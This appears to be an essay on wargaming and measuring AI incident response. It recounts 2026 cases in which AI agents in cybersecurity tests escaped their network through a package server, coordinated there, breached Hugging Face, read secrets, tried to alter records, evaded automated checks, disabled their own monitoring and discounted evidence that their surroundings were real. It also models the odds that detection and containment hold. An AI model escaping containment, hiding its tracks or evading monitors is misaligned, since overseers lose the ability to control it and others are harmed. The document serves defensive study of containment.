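*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recorded whether defenses worked. In the game, an AI agent helped one person supervise all the drones guarding a military base. The blue team listed the losses it had to prevent, worked back to the commands that could cause them, and chose defenses. The red team used a similar method to design attacks, with only partial knowledge of the system.

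Red came up with 21 attacks. Blue had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. The slides give these outcomes without identifying who decided them. Three attacks on the drones' ability to warn of intruders show how different the rulings could be:

| Red's attack | Blue's defense | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as friendly troops | Printed tags that identify friendly troops | Attack fails |
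| Wear patterns designed to confuse the drones' image recognition | Extra training and filtering of images, which Blue had considered | Needs a practical test |
| Create puzzling signals that draw a drone away | None | Attack succeeds |

The first ruling may be a hand wave. The tags are patterns similar to QR codes, so an intruder who photographed one could presumably print a copy. Blue's defense might still work if the base controlled the tags carefully, but the slides don't mention a check.

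The second ruling is the most useful because it leaves open a question that discussion can't settle. However, the published totals have no category for undecided attacks. The attacks that succeeded, partly succeeded or failed add up to 21, so the researchers apparently counted this attack among them. A reader who saw only the totals wouldn't know that at least one outcome still depended on a test.

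### Rehearsing the aftermath

Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Wilkins (2026) retold the story for Futurism in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* and compared the sessions to Pentagon war games.

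In these scenarios containment has already failed, so nobody has to rule on whether it would hold. Epstein's exercise about the Hugging Face breach also starts in the aftermath. OpenAI confirmed only that it holds exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". It may also drill its staff in stopping an agent, but the reported sessions give no evidence of how well the staff would do it.

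### What the scripts take for granted

Most exercise scripts start after someone has detected the incident. The facilitator's announcement gives players a timely and accurate alert, and they know it matters because they don't expect an exercise about a false alarm. A real responder has to decide whether a strange signal is worth waking someone for.

The players' proposals also add assumptions. If a team says it will check the logs, find the agent's owner and shut the agent down, it assumes that the logs are accurate, the owner is known and the shutdown works. Unless someone questions these assumptions, they become part of the exercise's result.

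Exercise designers also make an assumption about who or what causes the incident. One company in CISA's first exercise described it as simulating the compromise of a critical AI system, with the AI as the target. But Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional and involved no attacker. In July 2026 the AI systems were the intruders, and their developer had taken part in CISA's exercise.

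### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 11, 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure how well the models could attack. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online by exploiting flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages.

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the warnings its staff saw and the decisions they made. Around May 26, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The team also saw an agent using the package server as a message board, where agents left notes for each other.

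On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the cybersecurity test and found the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The agents' activity knocked the server out late on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6. A rebuilt server was running early on July 6, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuild.

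Responders had found the message board on June 27, but when the leaders in charge of incident response approved these repairs, they hadn't grasped its importance and may not have known it existed. Participants in CISA's exercises practised passing information between organizations, but in this incident an important fact didn't reach the right people within one company.

Once inside Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the company still didn't know which AI model was responsible.

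OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an alert flagged agents inside OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

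Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models by July 23, and it ended training and use of the main model on July 25. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29.

### Judging the missed warnings

The decision of June 27 looks bad now, but a network scan isn't surprising in a test of hacking ability. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar but harmless alerts they saw. Still, the responders had found agents using a supply server to move around the network, which is much more worrying than a scan. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

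OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is here ruling on a defense that it built and that did not run during the incident. The monitoring examines the models' written reasoning and actions, so OpenAI could support the claim about detection by running it on the old records. OpenAI did something similar with a different safeguard, in which a second model reviews risky actions. In early experiments, that safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

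However, replaying records can't show what the staff would have done after the page. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, they received a warning and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule might have changed the June decision, but the claim about an earlier page doesn't show that it would have.

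Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, to review only the events of July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the breach but not the sighting in May, the decision in June or the response on July 19. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of those events, although much of it is unflattering to the company.

The cause was also more ordinary than in a typical script about a hostile AI. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), the law professor Deven Desai objects to headlines about agents "going rogue" because they suggest the companies could have done little about it. The record supports him on this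 point, since OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the test.

### Other incidents of 2026

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was two to four months, but these dates alone don't show how much of it came before OpenAI discovered the breach and how much came after.

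*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this behavior reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

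These incidents began as exercises, and the organizers wrongly assumed that the network was closed. An umpire could have ruled correctly on every attack inside the simulation and still missed the damage outside it. Mapping Ignorance mentions that Google's Gemini similarly got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity experiments.

Anthropic first disclosed such a case on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says the OpenAI incident sparked the later admissions by Anthropic and Meta. If so, those disclosures came when they did partly because of another company's incident, which planners cannot count on.

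In another case, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026) report that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam label kept the harm small, but Anthropic's own controls had not stopped the tip.

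In October OpenAI also described cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

### The assumptions against the record

The table compares common assumptions in exercises with what happened. It labels each delay because noticing an incident, acting on it and telling others are separate jobs. A dash means the delay can't be worked out from the dates above.

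| Assumption | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices promptly | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20 | Detection: 9 days |
| The victim notices promptly | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders itself | Detection: probably under 3 days |
| Staff act on a warning | OpenAI let the test continue after the alert of June 27 | Action: 8 days, until it took the server offline |
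| Containment lasts | Agents got out again through the rebuilt server | Containment failed after about 47 hours |
| The logs are accurate | The known attempts to alter records did not affect the logs that OpenAI's monitors used | None known |
| Someone knows whose agent it is | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing the source | Identification: 4 days after the announcement |
| The shutdown works | OpenAI stopped the test runs but later found a related model still running | Shutdown: begun in 5.5 hours, finished in 10 days |
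| The test network is closed | A misconfiguration connected Claude models to real systems | – |
| The developer tells the victim promptly | OpenAI told Hugging Face as soon as it made the connection | Disclosure: same day |
| The developer tells the victim promptly | Australia's government heard in September about a breach in June | Detection and disclosure combined: 2 to 4 months |
| The developer tells the victim promptly | Police in Philadelphia complained about late notice of the false tip | Detection and disclosure combined: 2 months |

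The figure for Hugging Face is an estimate. The first known theft of its secrets was early on July 11, and the last dated activity on its systems was on July 13. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the intruders, so Hugging Face had presumably noticed them by July 13.

No single number in the table measures response time. OpenAI took nine days to discover its role in the Hugging Face breach, then hours to tell Hugging Face. OpenAI would have scored well in an exercise that measured only the second interval, but its call came a week after the break-in had ended.

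Speed matters more when the attackers are AI agents. The intruders at Hugging Face gained broad control in less than 13 hours, so a defender who noticed them after a day would have been too late to prevent it. A facilitator who announces the incident in the first minute of an exercise removes the delay that mattered most, which is the time defenders take to notice the attack.

### What went well

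Hugging Face did the best of the organizations involved. It noticed a kind of intruder that few companies had faced, stopped it and told the public within days, before knowing who was responsible. It also had good records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face did this work with its own open-source models. Cybersecurity Dive presented the attack as evidence of the limits of commercial American models for cyber defense, and Willison argued that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. A company that plans to investigate an attack with AI may therefore also be assuming, without having tested it, that the model will help.

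OpenAI missed or underrated three warnings before the breach, but it told Hugging Face the day it recognized its role and told the public the next day. Its response on July 5 was also quick by ordinary standards. Staff found the compromise, took the server offline and told the software's maker within about a day. They fixed the flaws they knew about, but restarted the tests before they understood how the agents had been cooperating.

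An exercise that assumed perfect concealment would have been too hard on the defense. Models in the OpenAI tests sometimes tried to erase or alter records of what they had done, but none of the attempts that OpenAI found changed the logs its monitors used. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that, according to METR and Redwood Research, the agents evaded automated checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding people. This evidence can't rule out a successful alteration, which would be harder to find than a failed one.

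The companies also cooperated well once they knew they had the same problem. They compared stolen credentials and account names and confirmed the link within a day. Participants in CISA's exercise series practised this kind of cooperation, which proved relevant here, and OpenAI had taken part in the first exercise. There is no way to tell whether the practice helped.

Organizers weren't necessarily wrong to leave detection out of these exercises, since most wanted to practise contacts and decisions. But attending one is no evidence that a company can stop its AI agents.

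### Incidents that nobody noticed

All these delays come from incidents that somebody found, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose agents cause 20 incidents a month for six months, and people notice half of them after a week and the other half after a year. At the end of the six months, people would know about almost all the quick cases but none of the slow ones. The average delay among known cases would be a week, when the true average is about six months.

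Some incidents may also be missing because a defense worked. If a monitor stops an agent within a minute, the company may treat the incident as a routine error and never publish it. Public cases therefore can't show how often containment fails.

Companies are now searching their old records for more cases, and Mapping Ignorance cites a report that they are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. Many may prove trivial, and the total will depend on what each company counts as an incident. The search is also more likely to find incidents that left a lot of evidence. The agents at Hugging Face left thousands of events to reconstruct, while the false police tip was a single message on a public website.

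## Estimating whether a defense would hold

The 2026 incidents went wrong at different steps. Staff underrated one warning, let a test continue after another warning, and took days to shut down every version of a model. An umpire who rules that the team "contains the agent" is guessing about all these steps at once. If the umpire estimates each step separately, other people can challenge each guess and replace some with measurements.

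### The interruption model

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a way to do this in the 1970s for guards at nuclear sites. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented a version that runs on a programmable calculator. (EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption.) Snell (2013), in *Report on Project Action Sheet PP05 Task 3*, gives the laboratory's formula for a whole security system:

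effectiveness = P(interruption) × P(neutralization)

Interruption means that guards arrive before the attackers finish, and in large enough numbers to make them stop and fight. Neutralization means that the guards then win, whether the attackers die, surrender or run away. The probability of neutralization is conditional on interruption.

If a site has only one sensor, interruption requires the sensor to detect the attackers, the alarm to reach the guards, and the guards to arrive in time:

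P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(in time)

To find the timing term, let *A* be the time the attackers still need when the alarm sounds, and *R* the guards' response time. The guards are in time if *A* − *R* is greater than zero. Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, assumes that both times follow normal distributions (bell curves) and are independent. Their difference then also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. So:

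P(in time) = Φ((mean of *A* − mean of *R*) / √(variance of *A* + variance of *R*))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If the two average times are equal, the guards have a 50% chance. If the guards are faster on average by one combined standard deviation, they have an 84% chance.

For a site with several sensors, the analyst goes through them in order, multiplies the chance that each one raises the first alarm by the chance that the guards would still arrive in time, and adds the results.

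Sasser describes an invented site where a camera in the yard detects 30% of intruders, and sensors on the building's outer door and an inner door detect 97% each. The alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time, and they take four minutes to respond. They have only a 35% chance of interrupting an intruder. When the outer door's alarm sounds, the intruder needs another 3.6 minutes on average to finish, so the guards usually arrive too late. When the inner door's alarm sounds, the intruder needs only six more seconds. The camera contributes 27 of the 35 percentage points, despite its low detection rate, because its alarm comes 7.6 minutes before the intruder would finish.

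Cutting the response time to three minutes raises the chance of interruption to about 88%, while improving the camera from 30% to 80% raises it only to 75%. In a Sandia class exercise, *Path Analysis* (2011), cutting the response time from 146 to 90 seconds raises the chance from 54% to 88%. Barriers that add two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 99%, and adding a fence sensor after that makes no visible difference.

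Sandia defines the critical detection point as the last sensor that still leaves the guards enough time to respond. According to Snell, exercises typically start with an alarm there, so they measure how well the guards fight but not whether anyone would have noticed the attack. An AI tabletop exercise that opens with the facilitator announcing the incident also fails to test whether anyone would have noticed it. Snell says tabletop exercises often address this problem by drawing a random number at each sensor to decide whether it detects the intruder.

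### An AI incident with invented numbers

Suppose the company's agent has begun corrupting customer records. The numbers here are invented. The staff have a 0.8 chance of noticing and a 0.7 chance of escalating the alert to someone who can act, and the revocation has a 0.9 chance of working once they attempt it. The chance that all three steps succeed is the product, 0.504.

The staff also have to finish responding before the agent finishes. From the moment they notice, the agent needs another 60 minutes on average to work through the remaining records, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The response takes 45 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The difference between the two times therefore averages 15 minutes in the staff's favor, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²), or 25 minutes. That average lead is 0.6 standard deviations, so the chance that the staff finish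 first is Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. The chance that the defense holds is 0.504 × 0.73, or about 0.37.

Now suppose the 45 minutes covered only the time until an administrator disables the account, and the agent's access token stays valid for another 45 minutes. The response then averages 90 minutes. With the same spread, the staff are behind by 1.2 standard deviations, so the timing term falls to 0.12 and the overall chance of success to about 0.06. This is a drop of more than four-fifths, caused by a detail about tokens that the umpire may not know.

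Faster revocation improves only one of the four terms in the calculation. Even if the response took no time, the total could not exceed 0.504, because the staff would still miss some incidents, fail to escalate others and sometimes revoke the wrong thing.

The bell curve fits human response times only roughly. Suppose the response takes 30 minutes four times in five, but 105 minutes when the person on call doesn't answer. The average is still 45 minutes. Calculating the two cases separately gives a 75% chance of responding in time, while the formula gives 66%. A company with records of real response times can use them directly, or simulate both times, as Tsvetkov proposes for nuclear sites.

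### When failures coincide

Multiplying the estimates is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps worked. For escalation, the umpire should ask, "When staff notice an incident like this, how often do they escalate it?" If people instead estimate each step across all incidents, multiplying assumes that the failures are independent.

Without that assumption, the chance that the defense holds in the example with a 45-minute response could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.70, rather than 0.37. The four steps fail in 20%, 30%, 10% and 27% of incidents. If no two failures ever happen in the same incident, the defense fails in 87% of incidents and holds in 13%. If the other steps fail only in incidents where escalation also fails, the defense fails in 30% and holds in 70%.

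Failures often coincide because they share a cause, such as a thin night shift. Suppose half of all incidents happen in office hours, when staff notice every incident and escalate 95% of them. The other half happen at night, when staff notice 60% and escalate 45% of those they notice. Multiplying the average rates for noticing (80%) and escalating (70%) gives 56%. Staff actually complete both steps in 61% of incidents, because failures at both steps are concentrated at night. But an attacker who can choose the hour can strike at night, when the figure is 27%.

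With other steps, conditions that help one succeed make another more likely to fail. An agent that changes thousands of records a minute is easy to notice but leaves little time to respond, while a slow one leaves plenty of time but may escape notice. The probability that the whole defense holds can then be lower than the product of the probabilities for each step.

Coinciding failures do much more harm among backup defenses, where any one working defense is enough to prevent the damage. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing. They also compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might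 defeat them, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how strong the correlation is.

There is some reason to expect strongly correlated failures when AI models check each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that models used to build, defend and test the same software share blind spots, and cites research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models grew more capable. A company that uses one model to watch an agent built on the same model therefore shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if the failures were independent.

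Sandia's own formula had a version of this problem. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, tells students to estimate interruption and neutralization for the same scenario. The course calculated the two in separate models and multiplied the results because proper simulations were impractical in class, though its slides describe this method as "now-discredited." Separate models may leave out details that affect both numbers, such as a diversion that delays some guards and leaves the rest outnumbered.

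### What trials without failure prove

The company could replace the guess of 0.9 for revocation with live tests. Suppose staff revoke the agent's access ten times and the revocation works every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.26. So at 95% confidence, ten successes in ten still allow a failure rate of up to about 26%.

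| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The limit of 26% is deliberately pessimistic. For a best estimate when the defenders win all *N* simulated battles, Snell suggests (*N* + 0.5)/(*N* + 1), which gives 95% for ten trials, since reporting a perfect 1.0 would be unusual. A careful report would give both the pessimistic limit and the best estimate.

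The table assumes that the trials are independent and resemble a real incident. Revoking the same account ten times on one quiet afternoon is closer to one trial than to ten. Mock attacks on nuclear sites are more realistic, but as Snell points out, they are so expensive that there are usually too few to estimate a probability with confidence.

Ten clean tests of revocation would do little to settle whether the defense in the example would hold. Its overall chance of holding is 0.30 if revocation works with the pessimistic probability of 0.74, and 0.41 if revocation always works. The company would learn more by timing the response.

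### Using the record of a whole class

An umpire can also estimate the outcome without working through the chain, by looking at how often similar defenses have held. Naval wargamers can do this for missile attacks on ships. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, Schulte (1994) collected attacks from 1967 to 1992 and sorted the targets by whether they could defend themselves and whether they did.

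| Target | Missiles that hit | Hit rate | Hit rate in later cases, roughly from 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no defenses | 57.5 of 63 | 91% | 98% |
| Could defend itself but didn't | 26 of 38 | 68% | 63% |
| Defended itself | 32 of 121 | 26% | 45% |

(The half is a near miss that sank a fishing boat.)

These rates come from real attacks, so they are a much better starting point than an umpire's hunch, but the umpire still has to choose which row applies. Ships in the middle row mostly had working weapons and crews who were surprised or inattentive. An umpire who assumes that the crew sees the missile coming is therefore using the 26% rate instead of the 68% rate.

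The 26% also combines fights with very different hit rates, and it describes neither side of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war well. Egyptian and Syrian boats fired 47 missiles at Israeli vessels that defended themselves, and none hit. The Israelis fired 50 at defended boats, and 19 (38%) hit.

Schulte read the rise to 45% as a trend in favor of the missile, but that figure comes from 20 missiles, nine of which hit. Five of the nine hits came from American ships firing on a single Iranian patrol boat in 1988. Without those five shots, the rate is four in 15, or 27%, almost the same as the long-run figure.

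Even these historical rates depend partly on rulings. Schulte didn't know whether the Libyan boats that American missiles hit in 1986 had fought back, and assumed that they had. In the Falklands War, HMS Ambuscade used a cloud of metal strips to decoy two missiles, which then flew on and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a converted merchant ship. Whether that defense succeeded depends on whether one is judging the protection of Ambuscade or of the whole fleet. Revoking one credential could similarly protect one database while the AI agent moves to another.

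Old hit rates can stay in use after the conditions that produced them have changed. Wills (2022) complains that analysts were still using Schulte's figures in 2018, although most of the ships in the data were small and defenses had changed. In a later article for the Center for Maritime Strategy, Wills sorted newer attacks into the same three groups. He estimates that in the Red Sea from November 2023 to March 2024, missiles hit 2% to 5% of the defenseless ships attacked and none of the defended ones. He considers the data too limited for firm conclusions.

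CSIS's *The Future of Seapower* counts 400 engagements between US warships and missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, with no hits on the warships. If these were independent trials, the hit rate would very likely be below 0.75% (three divided by 400). However, many of the missiles were probably aimed at other targets, and CSIS warns that the Houthis fired only small volleys, while a power such as China could fire far more. Naval Today's *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026) reports that Iran has since claimed to have struck two American destroyers and that US Central Command denied it.

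The rate for a "defended ship" could be close to zero or close to half, depending on the attacker. There is even less data on AI containment so far, because companies rarely publish the incidents they stop quickly. An observed rate is most useful as a check on the chain. If similar defenses have held a quarter of the time and the chain gives 90%, the umpire should be able to explain the difference.

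### Invented inputs and attackers who adapt

The 0.37 is a product of four guesses, but it could easily appear in a report as the plan's measured success rate. Snell calls expert judgment difficult to verify and notes that when experts disagree, there is no way to tell whether an estimate is valid. Splitting one opinion into four doesn't remove that problem, and someone who wants the plan to pass can raise each number slightly. Raising all four by 10% raises the product by about 46%.

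One reply is to give ranges. The table changes one estimate at a time, over a range that is also invented, and holds the others fixed.

| Estimate | Range | Chance that the defense holds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| Escalation | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.26 to 0.47 |
| Working revocation | 0.74 to 0.99 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Average response time | 90 to 20 minutes | 0.06 to 0.48 |

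The defense holds 3% of the time with every estimate at its worst and 80% with every estimate at its best. That range is too wide to support a confident ruling, and the umpire should say so. But the table shows where the uncertainty matters most. Two umpires who argue about whether the plan works may really disagree about response time, which the company can measure. Sandia built its graphics program to show designers which part of a security system most affected the result.

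A harder objection is that attackers respond to defenses. Wyss (2022), also of Sandia, argues that estimates of how likely an attack is depend in hidden ways on what people will decide, and are therefore probably not useful for managing risk. The chain avoids that estimate because it starts with an attack already under way. But an attacker can change the other terms by working quietly, striking at night or preparing a second way in.

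Sandia assumes that the attacker picks the best route. The analyst calculates how effective the defense is on each path to the target and scores the site by the lowest result. On the worst path, the intruder avoids detection while the guards still have time to respond, then hurries once it is too late for them to do so. This is a sensible way to handle an adaptive attacker, but it covers only the paths that someone has thought of. Snell says it is difficult to consider more than a few dozen. An analyst who listed escape routes for OpenAI's agents before July 2026 could easily have left out the server that supplied software packages.

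For the company's agent, the umpire can at least calculate the overall chance twice, once for each way the agent might respond to revocation. The 0.9 chance that revocation stops the agent fits one that keeps using the same credential until it stops working. If the agent would look for another credential, that chance might be only 0.2, and the overall chance would fall from 0.37 to 0.08. Nobody can be sure how the agent would behave, but staff can list the other credentials it could reach. If there are none, the higher figure is easier to justify.

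## Running a more honest test of an AI incident plan

In one night, a company can replace several of the guesses in such a calculation with measurements. Suppose a developer of large AI models lets an agent write code for its engineers. The agent finds an access key that someone left in a shared file and uses it to read a customer's stored documents, which nobody asked it to do. Under the company's plan, monitoring flags the activity, the engineer on call revokes the key within ten minutes, managers withdraw the model if the agent carries on, and the lawyers notify regulators in time.

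In an ordinary tabletop exercise, a facilitator would announce all this at ten in the morning to people who had kept the day free. For a more honest test, the organizers create a test key that opens only a store of fake documents and write a script that uses it every ten seconds, much as the agent would. They tell staff that a test will happen sometime this month, but only three people know it starts at 2:40 on a Wednesday morning.

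### The steps to run live

| Step | What staff do | What the organizers record | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing, until an alert arrives | Whether monitoring flags the script, and when | A real agent may be quieter than the script |
| Paging | The engineer on call answers and finds someone with authority to act | Minutes from alert to decision | Staff know that a test is due this month |
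| Revocation | Revoke the test key | Time of the last request that gets through | Other services may depend on a real key |
| Withdrawal | Take the model away from internal users for ten minutes | Whether a colleague can still reach any copy | Pressure from paying customers |
| Log retrieval | Fetch tonight's records and those from a random hour three weeks ago | Minutes until a colleague can tell which agent used which key | A real agent might alter records |
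| Legal notice | Draft it from the retrieved records alone | Hours taken, and errors compared with what the script did | Regulators' follow-up questions |

The organizers wait an hour for the monitoring to raise an alert. If none arrives, they record a miss and page the engineer themselves so that the later steps still go ahead. The colleague who looks for surviving copies of the model should work from a separate inventory, because the people who shut a model down search only the places they know about. OpenAI found another version still running in July after it thought it had finished the shutdown.

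Brennen advises companies to write a short-term containment plan before they deploy any AI system, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Ten minutes without the model doesn't test whether a team could work without it for that long, so the organizers should also ask each team how it would manage for three weeks. A team with no answer will press managers to switch the model back on early.

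Brennen also wants an incident policy to cover when staff should keep watching a misbehaving system and when they should step in. The engineer on call faces that choice at three in the morning. Revoking the key stops the agent from reading but may end the chance to learn what it was looking for. The live test shows which option the engineer picks and how long the decision takes, but not which would have been better.

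### Timing the legal notice

The lawyers have to decide whether a notice is required before they can time it. California requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

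California's threshold for reporting is high, however. According to *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that reads a customer's documents injures nobody, so the right answer in this exercise is probably that California requires no report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state reached the same conclusion about the Hugging Face breach.

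The company may still hear from the state, because members of the public can also submit confidential reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The threshold could change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that include wider incident reporting, verified containment protocols and a state power to order an immediate shutdown. These recommendations are not law, but a company that has timed its withdrawal step will know how quickly it could obey such an order.

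The EU's rules fit the scenario better. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) separates this duty from the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as AI safety components in products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, while most of the rules for high-risk systems will not take effect until December 2027 or August 2028.

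The precise deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that helps providers comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. If staff trace the activity to the agent at 3:30 on Wednesday morning and the lawyers classify it as a serious breach, the first report is due by 3:30 on Monday morning.

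That report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The analysis of root causes can come later, in updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must record what they do not yet know, so a draft that states its gaps is better than one that fills them with guesses. Because the organizers wrote the script, they can check the draft against the truth the same night, which nobody could do in a real incident.

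The organizers should report the time to detection separately from the time to notification, because the clock starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face breach, that took OpenAI nine days.

### Ruling on what is left

Umpires still have to judge whether the real agent would have looked for another key, whether managers would have withdrawn the model from every paying customer at four in the morning, and whether the customer would have noticed and locked its own storage. Wargamers have proposed several ways to make such rulings harder to bias.

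Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend written rules that the sponsor approves. For this exercise, one rule might let umpires declare the agent contained only if staff have listed every other credential it could reach. Without that list, the ruling is "untested", which the totals should count separately. The sponsor should approve the rules before the live steps start, since afterwards everyone will know which rules would help the plan.

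The same group's rule against umpires with a major stake excludes the head of security, who wrote the plan, and whoever controls the security budget. The budget holder could favor a pass to defend past spending, or a failure to justify more. A small company could swap umpires with another firm, if both can accept what the visiting umpires will learn. The group also recommends an independent board to review the design, the assumptions and the rulings.

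Each umpire writes down a probability and a reason before anyone speaks. The umpires then reveal their numbers, and anyone far from the rest explains why, because a plain median can discard the one informed estimate. Everyone then writes a second number. The median of the second round becomes the ruling, and the record includes both rounds. Umpires may also answer "not sure", an option that Epstein takes from Mouat's advice on matrix games, where many such votes suggest that a result is important and divisive. In this exercise, when an umpire answers "not sure", someone should look up the answer or add the question to the next live test.

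Epstein takes two further safeguards from a British Ministry of Defence handbook on influence wargaming. Organizers can change the umpires from one ruling to the next, and they can have someone attack the rulings as Red attacks a plan. Rotation stops one person's habits from shaping every result, though it doesn't make any single ruling more accurate. If the organizers choose the umpire for each case by lot, they can later see whether one umpire is consistently more generous.

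A few weeks later, an umpire who did not attend the exercise rules on the same written record without seeing the original decisions. If the two rulings on the second key differ, the report should give both. This works only if the record contains the facts and assumptions behind each decision, so the repeat ruling also tests the assumption log that Weuve and colleagues proposed. Each log entry should name someone who can check the assumption and a date for the check.

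Whatever the umpires decide, the group then spends half an hour on a branch in which the defense failed and the agent has a second key. This goes further than the 2017 group's demand that Blue be able to lose, because here Blue always has to face a loss. The branch gives staff practice with the fallback plan, and it should also reduce the pressure on umpires, since a generous ruling no longer lets anyone avoid working through a failure. The report has to keep the branch separate from the ruling, or readers will think the defense failed when the umpires ruled that it held.

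### Studying the umpires

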